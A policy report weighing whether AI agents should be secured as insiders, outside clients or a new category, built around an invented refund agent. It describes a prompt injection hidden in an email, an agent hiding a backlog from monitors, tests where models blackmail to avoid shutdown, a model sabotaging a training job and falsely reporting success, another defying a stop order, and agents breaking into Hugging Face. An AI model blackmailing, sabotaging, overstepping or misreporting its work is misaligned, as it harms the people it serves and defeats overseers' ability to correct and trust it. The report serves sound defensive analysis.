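# Should AI agents be secured as insiders, outside clients, or a new category?

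## AI agents, their credentials, and three ways valid access goes wrong

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, manage calendars and make payments, so agents need access to many of the mailboxes, databases and payment systems that employees use. Security engineers have long had ways to decide who gets such access and how far to trust them afterwards. A company can treat an agent much like an employee, like a program belonging to a stranger, or as a new category that fits neither comparison. Each choice rests on a trust model, which is the set of assumptions a security design makes about who or what may act and what the system must check.

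The choice already matters in practice. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of the AI company Perplexity, whose agents serve millions of users and thousands of enterprises.

### How an agent acts

There is no settled technical definition of an agent, but the working definitions agree on the main parts. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked companies and researchers for advice on securing agents. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools and leaves it some discretion in using them. In its reply, the AI developer Anthropic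 (2026) emphasized this discretion, describing an agent as a system that determines what actions to take and then takes them for a user.

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffolding, which Anthropic calls the harness, turns that text into action. It sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request to use one of them, such as looking up an order by its number. The harness passes the request to an ordinary program, often through an API (an interface for requesting data or actions from another program), and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the task is done or something stops it.

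Conventional software follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an agent works out its steps while it runs, from natural-language text that mixes instructions with outside material. For example, a customer's e-mail and the company's own instructions end up in the same stream. The company therefore cannot list every step beforehand, and may have trouble working out afterwards which text led to a given step.

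When an agent makes a mistake, the consequences depend largely on its surroundings. Anthropic compares two copies of a model that fall for the same trick. One runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few tools, and does little harm. The other can do more harm because it has broad access to files and a store of credentials.

### Who is asking, what they may do, and what anyone wanted

A credential, such as a password, key or token, proves to a computer system that its holder has a particular identity or right. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity defines the word more narrowly, as the record that binds an identity to a means of proving it, but the broad sense is more useful for agents. Many agents use tokens, pieces of data that their software attaches to requests. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent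 Identity and Authorization*, that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, relies mainly on the token standard OAuth to authorize agents. The receiving system examines the token but has no access to the reasoning that produced the request.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization establishes what they may do. Saltzer and Schroeder defined both terms in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where authorizing means granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is any person, program or agent to which a system assigns an identity and rights. They also call it the "unit of accountability", because when something goes wrong, the records lead back to a principal. In their airline example, two clerks can both prove who they are but have different rights. A reservation clerk may make and cancel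 bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, and a boarding clerk may also print the whole passenger list for a flight.

The same paper sets out the rule of least privilege, which is to grant a principal only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also reduces the number of programs that someone has to audit after a misuse. The rule is harder to apply to an agent, because its task does not come with a fixed list of steps, and Booth and colleagues put this to their readers as an open question. Part of the answer may be to narrow the agent's tools. Anthropic observes that an agent that needs to read e-mail does not necessarily need to read all of it, and that an agent that makes payments does not need to be able to pay every possible recipient.

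Most agents act on delegated authority, which is limited authority that one principal gives another to act for it. An agent may in turn delegate part of its task to a second agent. Zhou and Zhang call what the user hands over a grant, and distinguish it from an approval, in which a user or reviewer explicitly confirms a sensitive operation or widens the grant. They also warn that being able to invoke a tool on its list doesn't mean an agent is permitted to use it, since the grant determines what the agent may do.

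None of this establishes that anyone wanted the action. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, separate two questions that arise just before an agent's action takes effect. The first is whether the action would follow the rules, staying under budget and using only permitted files and tools. A program can answer that with a yes or a no and confirm the answer later. The second is whether the action would do what the user wanted. They argue that this can't be confirmed later, because the answer lies in a person's mind and the feedback that systems collect afterwards also reflects how things happened to turn out. At best, a system can give an estimate.

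This seems too strict for plain cases, since a shopkeeper who finds the customer records gone can say with some confidence that nobody wanted them deleted. But the check has to run before the deletion, and the shopkeeper can only make that judgment afterward.

*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, offers a partial remedy. In addition to the usual check that the principal is authorized to take an action, the system checks whether the action is relevant to the declared task by matching it against the resources and action types listed for that task. The extra check can only narrow the agent's rights, because every action must still pass ordinary authorization. However, an action can match the list and still be one that nobody wanted. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a severe case, in which a flawless cryptographic proof shows that an agent had valid authorization for the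 database from which it was leaking data.

Saltzer and Schroeder defined an act as unauthorized when it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information. They said the biggest complication is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. A machine can enforce only the permissions that somebody wrote down earlier to approximate what the person in control wants.

### The refund agent

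Suppose a retailer puts an agent in charge of its complaints mailbox. The agent reads customer emails, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to $200 and sends replies. It also manages the complaint queue, so it can close complaints and delete entries. It has its own account and valid tokens for the mailbox, the order database, the payment service and the queue. The payment service checks the amount of a refund but not the reason for it, so it would refuse a justified refund of $250 and pay an unjustified one of $150.

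An e-mail arrives with a line of white text on a white background, asking for the names and addresses of other recent customers. A human reader would miss the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the message and follows it. The agent looks up the orders and sends the addresses in its reply. This is manipulation, in which an attacker's content steers an agent into misusing its access. The line is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content that an agent reads and follows as if it came from its user. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes a similar case in which an e-mail from an unknown sender directs an agent to collect sensitive messages from a user's inbox and forward them to the attacker.

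The agent is allowed to look up orders and send replies. Zhou and Zhang stress that the right to read a document need not include the right to transmit it, and a careful retailer would write a rule that lets the agent read addresses but not send them. Without such a rule, the agent can leak an address by combining two permissions that are harmless separately.

In misalignment, an agent pursues a goal its developers or deployers did not intend, with no attacker involved. The retailer's agent might close complaints unread because that makes its backlog look small, without instructions to do so from an e-mail or from anyone at the retailer. Perhaps its training, or the retailer's own performance measure, rewarded a short queue, so the agent pursues a short queue rather than the customer satisfaction that a short queue was supposed to indicate. Closing a complaint is routine, so a manager who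 looked only at the totals would see an unusually productive agent.

In the last case, overreach, the agent pursues a sound goal it was given but takes a permitted step that nobody meant to authorize. Suppose an employee tells the agent to remove duplicate complaints. The agent finds two messages from one customer about one order and deletes the later one, but the first complained of a broken lamp and the second complained that the replacement was broken too. The agent goes through the whole queue this way and deletes genuine complaints along with the duplicates. Anthropic describes an agent told to delete all e-mails from the last month and all e-mails from a specific person. The agent deletes both sets, but the user meant only that person's e-mails from the last month. Anthropic adds that agents are useful because they find paths the user did not spell out, and the same ability causes this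 kind of harm.

Overreach and misalignment can look alike. Someone who found only the missing complaints could not tell whether the agent had misread its instruction or was hiding its backlog. They would have to check the instruction, the records of the agent's work and its conduct in other cases. This is worth checking because clearer wording may well prevent overreach but would probably do little about misalignment. The Frontier Model Forum's term "misaligned agent actions" also covers actions that result from prompt injection or accumulated errors. This report uses "misalignment" more narrowly and excludes both.

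In all three cases, the refund agent uses a valid credential and passes both authentication and authorization. Nobody steals a password or gets past the $200 limit. The retailer can stop the agent by revoking its tokens, but only after someone notices the problem.

### How the failures compare with CAISI's list

CAISI's request also names three kinds of risk, but sorts them by what has happened to the model. The three are attacks during training or use, such as poisoned training data or prompt injection; models with deliberately placed backdoors; and uncompromised models whose behavior still threatens a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

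Manipulation belongs with the attacks, but it covers only those that work through what a deployed agent reads. Poisoned training data and backdoors alter the model itself, often before the retailer has seen it, and defending against them begins with the model's supplier. They fall outside the refund agent's three failures, although a backdoor that released addresses at a trigger word would use the same valid tokens. Misalignment closely matches the uncompromised models. The request gives the example of "specification gaming", in which a model satisfies the letter of a goal but misses its point. An agent that closes complaints without reading them is doing this.

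Overreach fits less easily under that heading, because the examples in the request concern wrong or distorted goals, and the agent with the duplicates had the right goal. Anthropic's reply made the related point that NIST's existing frameworks have no category for a failure in which nothing malfunctioned. Newer government guidance, written chiefly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, comes closer to providing one. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a control incident by "uninstructed" actions, which are significant steps that neither the operator nor an adversary directed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. This definition can cover both misalignment and overreach, but it excludes manipulation.

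### Four answers

The retailer's defenses depend on how it classifies the agent. It can treat the agent as an insider, someone or something with authorized access to its resources, and apply the vetting, monitoring and response that organizations use against harm from their own people. It can treat the agent as an outside client, a program outside the organization that may use only a published interface and any of whose requests might be hostile. It can adopt zero trust, under which the system checks every request against policy and doesn't trust a request more because of where in the network it comes from. Or it can conclude that agents differ enough from both employees and ordinary programs to need a category with its own identities and rules.

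The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes agents deployed within an organization, which can pose insider threats, from agents that face the public, which are more exposed to untrusted input. The refund agent fits both descriptions because it holds internal rights and reads mail from anyone.

Respondents to CAISI's request for information did not agree on one answer either. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed more than 80 replies and found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. A large group nevertheless wanted agents to have their own identities, with unique credentials and narrow permissions. These positions are compatible, because a system can give an agent its own identity and still apply existing rules to it. Some of the support for agent identities was also commercial. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several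 respondents were promoting their own approach to identity as the foundation. CAISI's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

Unlike the other three answers, zero trust is a way of checking requests. It doesn't settle whether the sender is an insider or an outsider, so a company can combine it with either view. Wallsten and Oh Lam found one such combination in the reply from the telecommunications company Ericsson, which described agents as "new insiders" under zero trust. The retailer could give the refund agent a staff account and a supervisor while the order database still checks every lookup. Or it could keep the agent outside, connect it through the kind of API it offers to delivery firms, and check every call there.

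## Insider-threat programs and how far they fit an agent

If the retailer gives the refund agent a staff account and a supervisor, it may already have rules for managing the agent. Many organizations vet and monitor their staff through an insider-threat program, which assumes that some people with valid access will misuse it, through malice or by mistake. The refund agent could also misuse its access, but these programs were developed for people, and several of their measures depend on facts about people that aren't true of software.

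### What makes someone an insider

Official definitions disagree about whether an insider is anyone with access or only someone who misuses it. In 2012, the US National Insider Threat Task Force defined "insider threat" as the threat that an insider will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The definition, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), lists espionage, terrorism, unauthorized disclosure and the loss or degradation of a department's resources as forms of harm. Under this wording, access alone makes someone an insider, and the threat is what they might do with it. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines the term for organizations in general and includes complacent and unintentional acts as well as malicious ones.

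For many years Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government's technical authority for personnel security, defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. In 2023 it changed the definition to any person who has, or previously had, authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, point out that this expanded the category from a small minority to everyone. NPSA now calls the dangerous minority "insider threats".

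Martin, a former head of the body that became NPSA, and Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, keep the narrower idea. They define an insider as a person who betrays the trust placed in them and acts in ways that could do harm. They say the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

Read literally, both NPSA definitions exclude the refund agent because it is not a person. If "entity" replaces "person", the agent meets the 2023 definition as soon as it receives its tokens, and it remains an insider after the retailer switches it off. Under NPSA's older definition, whether an agent qualifies depends on the purpose for which it uses its access. An agent that closes complaints unread to shorten its queue qualifies, because nobody authorized that purpose. An agent that deletes genuine complaints while clearing out duplicates probably does not, because an employee gave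 it the task of removing duplicates. The manipulated agent is a borderline case, because the unauthorized purpose is the attacker's. CISA's general definition covers the harm in all three cases, because it does not require intent.

Martin and Mercer's definition is harder to apply. "Betrayal" usually implies that someone knew better, but their insiders range from deliberate to unwitting and from self-directed to directed by an outsider. That range covers all three failures, but it leaves the word "betrays" with little meaning, because a clerk who misreads an instruction has not betrayed anyone in the ordinary sense. The retailer has to set up its defenses before it knows whether the agent will cause harm, so the broad definition, which counts anyone or anything with authorized access as an insider, is more practical.

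### The parts of a program

Insider-threat programs start with vetting. An employer checks an applicant's identity documents, criminal record and work history, and for a sensitive post may also look for debts, psychological vulnerabilities or ties to hostile groups. This vetting relies on a person having a single identity and a past that helps predict their conduct. Martin and Mercer concede that none of these checks applies directly to an AI system, but they suggest substitutes. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, could serve as a CV. Examining the training data could replace checks on an applicant's associates. A body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems.

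The program would rely mostly on testing before deployment, which is easier with an agent than with a person. Martin and Mercer think it might be possible to evaluate a model in a day, given enough resources, because a model does not tire and automated tests run quickly. The retailer could send the refund agent ten thousand invented complaints before it dealt with any customers. But good results can mislead, because Martin and Mercer note that models tuned to follow instructions tend to be easier to manipulate. The agent that does best in an ordinary trial may therefore be the one that obeys a stranger's e-mail. They also want evaluations kept private so that bad actors cannot game them.

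Next the employer grants the access that goes with the role. This works fairly well for people because jobs change slowly and one person can read only a limited amount in a day. Even so, employees tend to accumulate access, often because nobody cancels their old rights when they change roles. Security staff call this privilege creep. Some insiders also widen their access on purpose, as Edward Snowden did before taking large amounts of classified US government information.

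The equivalent for an agent is its own account, with permissions limited to its task. Martin and Mercer see two difficulties. First, organizations use AI because it can process large volumes of data, so they are inclined to give it access to a lot of data. Second, an agent might persuade a systems manager to widen its permissions by claiming that it cannot finish its work without them. The claim would often be true, so the manager would find it hard to refuse.

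Separation of duties divides a sensitive transaction between people, so that the clerk who requests a payment is not the one who approves it. It relies on their independence, since a dishonest clerk would have to take the risk of looking for an accomplice. The retailer's refund agent has no such check, because it reads the complaint, decides whether it is justified, pays the refund and closes the case. The retailer could give one of those steps to a person, which would add delays, or to a second model. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other's outputs, much as colleagues may notice that something is wrong with a peer.

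Once someone has access, the employer monitors how they use it. The employer collects access logs and reports from managers and colleagues, and looks for departures from the person's usual conduct. An accountant who normally opens forty files a day stands out after copying four thousand one night. Most cases are less obvious. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes Mika Aalto, chief executive of the security company Hoxhunt, describing insider threats as "needles in boxes of needles", because the people being monitored are authorized users doing their jobs.

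An agent's harness can record every tool call and the text that came before it, a fuller record than any employer has of a clerk. It is hard to decide what counts as normal, though, because the refund agent's behavior depends on what arrives in its mailbox. After a faulty batch of lamps, it may rightly pay five times as many refunds as the day before. A tight statistical baseline would flag that increase, and one loose enough to allow it would miss a reply that leaked three addresses. Checks tied to the task would probably work better, such as confirming that every refund matches an order and that no reply contains another customer's data.

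Agents lack some of the signs managers watch for in people, such as a grievance or money trouble. Martin and Mercer say it is even harder to know what to look for in an AI insider than in a human one, because so little is known about the psychology of language models. They also expect an AI insider to be harder to catch, because it works faster than people and has probably been trained on every known insider case. Monitoring also becomes less effective when models do more of their reasoning where monitors can't see it, a trend the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

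When monitoring finds a possible threat, the program intervenes. CISA's 2020 guide, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, describes engaging people who are "on the path to a hostile, negligent, or damaging act". A manager might talk to the employee, offer help, restrict their access or begin disciplinary proceedings. These steps rely on the employee being able to change their behavior and having something to lose, such as a salary or a reputation.

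Martin and Mercer list sanctions among their measures for AI, with decommissioning as the example. Decommissioning removes a bad agent, but an agent has no career to lose, and there is little reason to expect the prospect of being decommissioned to keep it honest. Martin and Mercer direct deterrence at outsiders who might try to manipulate an organization's AI, and who should expect the organization to thwart and expose them.

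In other ways, intervening is easier with an agent than with an employee. The retailer can pause an agent in the middle of a task without a hearing or a lawyer, and a false alarm does not damage anyone's livelihood. The US government has started to provide procedures for this. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that NIST, CISA and NSA listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents involving rogue agents.

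The program's last task is to remove access when someone leaves. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that, for involuntary departures, CISA's current guide recommends removing physical and remote access based on risk, recovering equipment and preventing unescorted visits afterwards. The employer can't recover what the person knows, and Martin and Mercer note that some insiders continue to do harm after leaving.

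Their table of measures includes exit procedures for human insiders but has no matching entry for AI. They think a model is unlikely to turn hostile because someone is about to decommission it, and they doubt that a removed system could go on causing harm as a hostile former employee can. That seems too relaxed, because switching off the refund agent does not cancel its tokens. Any program that holds a copy can use them until they expire or the retailer revokes them. The agent may also have passed part of its authority to a second agent that is still running. A more speculative worry is self-exfiltration, an attempt by a model to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) elsewhere, which Pistillo and colleagues list among the behaviors that researchers have observed in tests.

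### Copies and updates

Fifty agents built on one model have the same weights and often the same instructions, so an e-mail that steers one may well steer them all, whereas a trick that fools one of a retailer's fifty human clerks may not fool the next, because they are different people.

This matters most for separation of duties. Suppose two checkers each miss one bad refund in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one bad refund in a hundred gets past both. If the second checker is a copy of the first and goes wrong on exactly the same messages, the figure stays at one in ten. With real copies, the rate would probably be somewhere between the two, because a model set up to look for fraud reads an e-mail differently from one set up to satisfy a customer. Martin and Mercer's proposal to mix vendors should help, although models trained on much of the same public text may share some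 weaknesses. An ordinary program that compares each refund with the order history would fail in different ways from either model.

Updates cause a different problem because a model's behavior can change overnight when a developer releases a new version, whereas people's habits and loyalties usually shift gradually. Martin and Mercer warn that a system already in use may get less scrutiny at an upgrade than it got before its first deployment, even though new training data may alter its outputs. They also say that a commercial model is one part of a larger system, and that the vendor can alter any part of it without telling users. They think this is a more likely explanation for reported declines in models' performance over time, which some researchers have compared to dementia.

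An organization can also change an agent's behavior by accident, through well-meaning edits that developers make to its instructions over time. Martin and Mercer call this "prompt-rot".

Updating an agent is like replacing an employee and giving the new one the old one's badge. The retailer should repeat its tests whenever the model or its instructions change, and start a new baseline for monitoring. Automated tests cost far less than vetting a person again. But the retailer needs to know about updates, so its contract with the supplier should require notice of them or let the retailer stay on a fixed version.

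### How well the programs work on people

The evidence that these measures work on people is thin. Martin and Mercer write that many personnel security practices have only a limited basis in empirical evidence, and they call the discipline immature compared with cyber security. Practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable signs that someone is becoming an insider. Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with only a slightly higher risk. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on the nature and origins of insider risk "flimsy" for humans and AI alike. This admission carries some weight because one of them used to head Britain's authority on the subject.

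Statistics accompanying insider-threat guidance mostly measure the size of the problem. Security Today reports that CISA's guide cites an estimated average annual cost of $17.4 million for insider incidents in 2024, up from $16.2 million in 2023, and an average of 81 days to contain an incident. SecureWorld cites industry research that found 77 percent of organizations had lost data through insiders in the previous 18 months, and about a fifth of those had more than 20 incidents. For 41 percent, the most serious incident cost between $1 million and $10 million.

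None of these figures compares similar organizations with and without a program, so they can't show how much harm a program prevents. The totals also probably miss some of the worst cases, because capable insiders hide what they do. And an organization that improves its monitoring may report more incidents just because it finds more.

If the refund agent handles 200 e-mails a day, it will get through 16,200 in the 81 days given by the containment figure. A program that relies on someone opening an investigation and interviewing colleagues is too slow for that, so the retailer would need automatic checks that can stop an action before it takes effect.

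### The argument that a misaligned model is an insider

Pistillo and colleagues make the boldest case for extending these programs to AI. Their policy memorandum comes from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior. They argue that in high-stakes government work, where models may handle classified information and deal with cleared staff, misaligned models pose an insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human insiders.

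One definition of insider risk, drawn from federal frameworks, is authorized access combined with actions that can damage national security, whether or not the insider intends the damage. This is broad enough to include ordinary software. A backup script with a valid account and a bug can destroy records, but nobody would propose to vet it like an employee. An agent differs from the script because it chooses its own steps. That difference is not part of the definition, so meeting the definition does not show that measures designed for people will suit an agent.

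The next premise is that models already have the access. Pistillo and colleagues point to models on the US Department of War's classified networks and to GenAI.mil, a military AI platform with more than 1.3 million users. Staff can build agents there, and the department has authorized those agents to work with its most sensitive unclassified data. This is evidence of where models run, but much weaker evidence of what each one can do there. A model that summarizes documents an officer has pasted in may have no way to send them anywhere. An agent with its own account and a set of tools is a better example of an insider. The premise therefore holds only for some deployments, and a department would have to check its agents one by one.

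The memorandum then argues that models can take harmful misaligned actions. In research settings, models have committed sabotage and blackmail, disclosed information without authorization, and tried to mislead their overseers. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model that does this in a controlled adversarial test will not necessarily do so in deployment, though they say occasional anomalous behavior has already occurred in real use. This evidence is enough to justify precautions, but risk also depends on how often such actions occur, and the memorandum does not estimate a rate.

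Martin and Mercer doubt that the models in such tests mean to deceive anyone. In one experiment, a model acted on an insider tip about a stock and hid its reasons from its manager. Martin and Mercer attribute this partly to the prompt, which said that management disapproved of insider trading but did not make clear that this disapproval should limit the pursuit of profit. Their objection barely weakens Pistillo and colleagues' argument, because Pistillo and colleagues' definition does not require intent and a leaked file does the same harm either way. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions help mainly when the model misunderstood its manager.

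From these premises Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the two risks are functionally indistinguishable, but the strength of their claim varies. In one passage they write only that the risk from models "can be" indistinguishable from the risk from people, while in their conclusion they write that models themselves have become indistinguishable from human personnel. The weaker claim is reasonable, since a leaked secret does a department the same harm whether a model or a person leaked it. The stronger claim does not follow, because an insider-threat program tries to act on the causes of harm, and threats of punishment or differences between colleagues have no reliable equivalent among copies of a model.

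Pistillo and colleagues' last premise is that most existing frameworks, though not all, refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not apply to models. They suggest that models may therefore pose a greater risk than people, whom insider-threat programs already cover. This overlooks protections outside those programs. In May 2026, for example, CISA (2026) and other security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic AI. An agent left out of the insider rules is not wholly unregulated, although a department might have nobody whose job is to investigate it.

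Pistillo and colleagues make recommendations that are more convincing than their comparison of models to people. They want departments to test models adversarially in conditions close to actual use, to monitor them continuously and block misaligned actions, and to add controls that limit the harm from any model that evades testing and monitoring. They also want rules on which behaviors disqualify a model from access. A department could adopt all of these measures without believing that a model resembles a person.

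An agent is most like an employee when it has its own account, broad internal access and a long-running job, and misbehaves without any outside attacker. Defenses designed to detect intruders will miss such an agent, just as they miss a dishonest employee. The organization can only find out whether its trust was justified by monitoring what the agent does after it has access.

### CISA's revised guide

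CISA published a new edition of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on September 9, 2026, the first revision since 2020, and reports differ on what it says about AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the agency said that the new AI material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, and SecureWorld describes it the same way. Security Today reports that the guide warns about phishing messages and deepfakes that deceive employees, but also about insiders with privileged access who could poison training data, alter a model's parameters or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI systems.

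So the guide appears to cover more than the deception of staff. But in each of these examples, the insider is a person who damages AI, misuses it or is deceived by it. None of the three outlets reports any provision for an agent as the insider, and SecureWorld states that the guide does not cover the risk that AI systems themselves create.

Some security executives consider this a serious omission. Rex Booth of SailPoint told SecureWorld that insiders now include machine accounts and AI agents, and Morey Haber of BeyondTrust warned about agents with broad and often persistent permissions. Both companies sell identity-security products and would benefit if customers agreed. Still, their concern applies to the refund agent, whose tokens keep working whether or not anyone is watching.

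CISA may have good reason to keep its advice on agents in a separate document. Its insider guide is for security and human resources staff, who handle workplace violence and difficult dismissals as well as data loss, and much of it would make no sense for software. The guide's advice on governance applies more easily to agents. According to Security Today, the guide recommends a group drawn from physical security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy teams, which can pool what they know about a worrying case. The retailer could add whoever runs its agents to that group. If complaints began to disappear, the group could then consider both an employee and the refund agent as possible causes from the start.

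### The program and the refund agent

When the hidden line in an e-mail asks for other customers' addresses, the refund agent is like a clerk facing a convincing fraudster. Employers try to prepare clerks for this with awareness training. Martin and Mercer's equivalent for AI is to train the users, which would not help here because nobody at the retailer reads the e-mail before the agent acts on it. Vetting the agent would help more. The retailer can send it test messages with hidden instructions before launch and after each update, although these tests only cover tricks someone has thought of.

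A better defense is what Martin and Mercer call an exit control. A data loss prevention program could scan each outgoing reply and block any that contained the address of someone other than the recipient. This would work even if the agent had been fooled. An alert to the supervisor would come too late, because the addresses would already have been sent with the reply.

The program is more useful against misalignment. An agent that closes complaints unread will probably do so many times, which gives the retailer a chance to notice. The daily totals will look excellent, so the supervisor needs to compare the list of closed complaints with the record of messages the agent opened, and to read a sample of the cases. Separation of duties would also help, if the customer or another employee had to confirm that a complaint was settled before it left the queue. Once the retailer finds the problem,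 it can take away the agent's right to close complaints and stop rewarding a short queue. A warning like one given to a clerk might change the agent's instructions, but the retailer could not assume that it had changed the agent's goal.

This works less well if the agent conceals what it is doing. An agent could briefly open each message before closing it, and the two records would agree. The retailer would then have only the sample of cases and complaints from customers who got no answer. Dishonest employees create the same difficulty, which is one reason human insiders can go undetected for years.

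Overreach is closer to an honest mistake. Vetting might not reveal it, because the agent has no hidden goal and may handle ordinary duplicates well. Monitoring could catch a sudden run of deletions, but an agent can empty a queue before a supervisor reads the alert. The retailer would do better to limit how many complaints the agent can delete without approval, and to keep deleted entries for a month so that staff can restore them. A careful employer would put the same limits on a new clerk. But the clerk might have opened the second message about the lamp and asked a colleague whether it was really a duplicate, and an insider-threat program has no measure that reliably makes an agent stop and ask.

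## Agents that misuse valid access with no attacker involved

The refund agent and its failures are invented. The evidence that real models misuse valid access without an attacker comes from staged tests and a few incidents. Much more of that evidence concerns misalignment than overreach, partly because researchers have gone looking for misalignment.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called "agentic misalignment". TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes stress tests in simulated companies, in which researchers gave a model control of an e-mail account and put it under pressure. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a paper on agents that cover up crimes, the pressure came from a threat to replace the model or a conflict between its goal and the company's.

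In the best-known scenario, the company planned to take the model offline, and the model threatened to expose an engineer's affair if the company went ahead. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Another scenario gave the model a way to send confidential files to a competitor. In the most extreme scenario, which the researchers called "highly improbable", a model could leave an executive to die by canceling an emergency alert.

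The model sent the threats from an e-mail account the researchers had given it, so an ordinary access check would have allowed the messages.

The percentages measure how often an agent chose blackmail after the researchers had supplied both the motive and the secret. The chance that a working agent blackmails someone is that rate multiplied by the chance that it ever meets such a situation, which nobody knows. If, for example, one working agent in a million did, a rate of 96 percent would mean roughly one case of blackmail per million agents.

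In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the behavior to a gap in training. Anthropic had taught its Claude 4 models good behavior mostly through conversations, with few examples of tool use. Kutasov and colleagues think a model in the blackmail test treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on how AI characters in such stories tend to act. In a related test on research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

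### What newer models do

Models from 2026 do much better on the original tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, reran the espionage and blackmail scenarios. In the espionage scenario, every model refused to send the files. In the blackmail scenario, some answers reached the length limit partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

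Anthropic's experiments suggest that training a model against a known test is a poor way to fix the underlying problem. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing temptations like those in the tests, and its average misalignment rate across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for refusing cut the rate to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A retailer choosing a model should therefore give little weight to a good score on a published test.

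In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures by inventing workplaces and refining the scenarios until models misbehaved. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as the research agent on a fictional project to remove a model's capacity for introspection. When the agent objected, the project lead overruled it and restricted where it could post. The agent then replaced the training job's data with zeros, so the job ran for three hours and changed practically nothing. The agent reported a successful run and admitted the switch only when the lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved data.

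Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario and hid it in 11. Among the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention, and only once. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, put jobs on hold or changed files in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team.

Twenty runs leave a wide margin of error. A result of 11 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 74 percent under the Wilson interval, the study's statistical method. A model that hid nothing in 20 runs might still hide something up to 16 percent of the time in the same scenario. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, but it hid its interference only slightly more often in those runs than in the others.

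A second scenario put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. In one run he asked it to tidy a spreadsheet, and it removed the line that recorded a $35,000 payment to him. Lynch and colleagues call this harmful compliance, because the bad goal was the founder's. In another run the model acted against him. It passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure and, after he had told it to stop acting, warned the investors not to rely on his figures. That counts as misalignment even though many people would approve of it. An employer cannot assume the agent is right, since an agent that has read half the files may be just as willing to accuse an innocent person.

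The research agent and the laptop agent each acted against a clear instruction. Lynch and colleagues picked these transcripts because they were striking, so the transcripts are evidence that instructions can fail, but not of how often they do.

The same report cites one case outside the laboratory. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. How to classify the case depends on what the agent's owner had told it to do. If the owner asked for a confrontation, this would be misuse by the owner, not misalignment.

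### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

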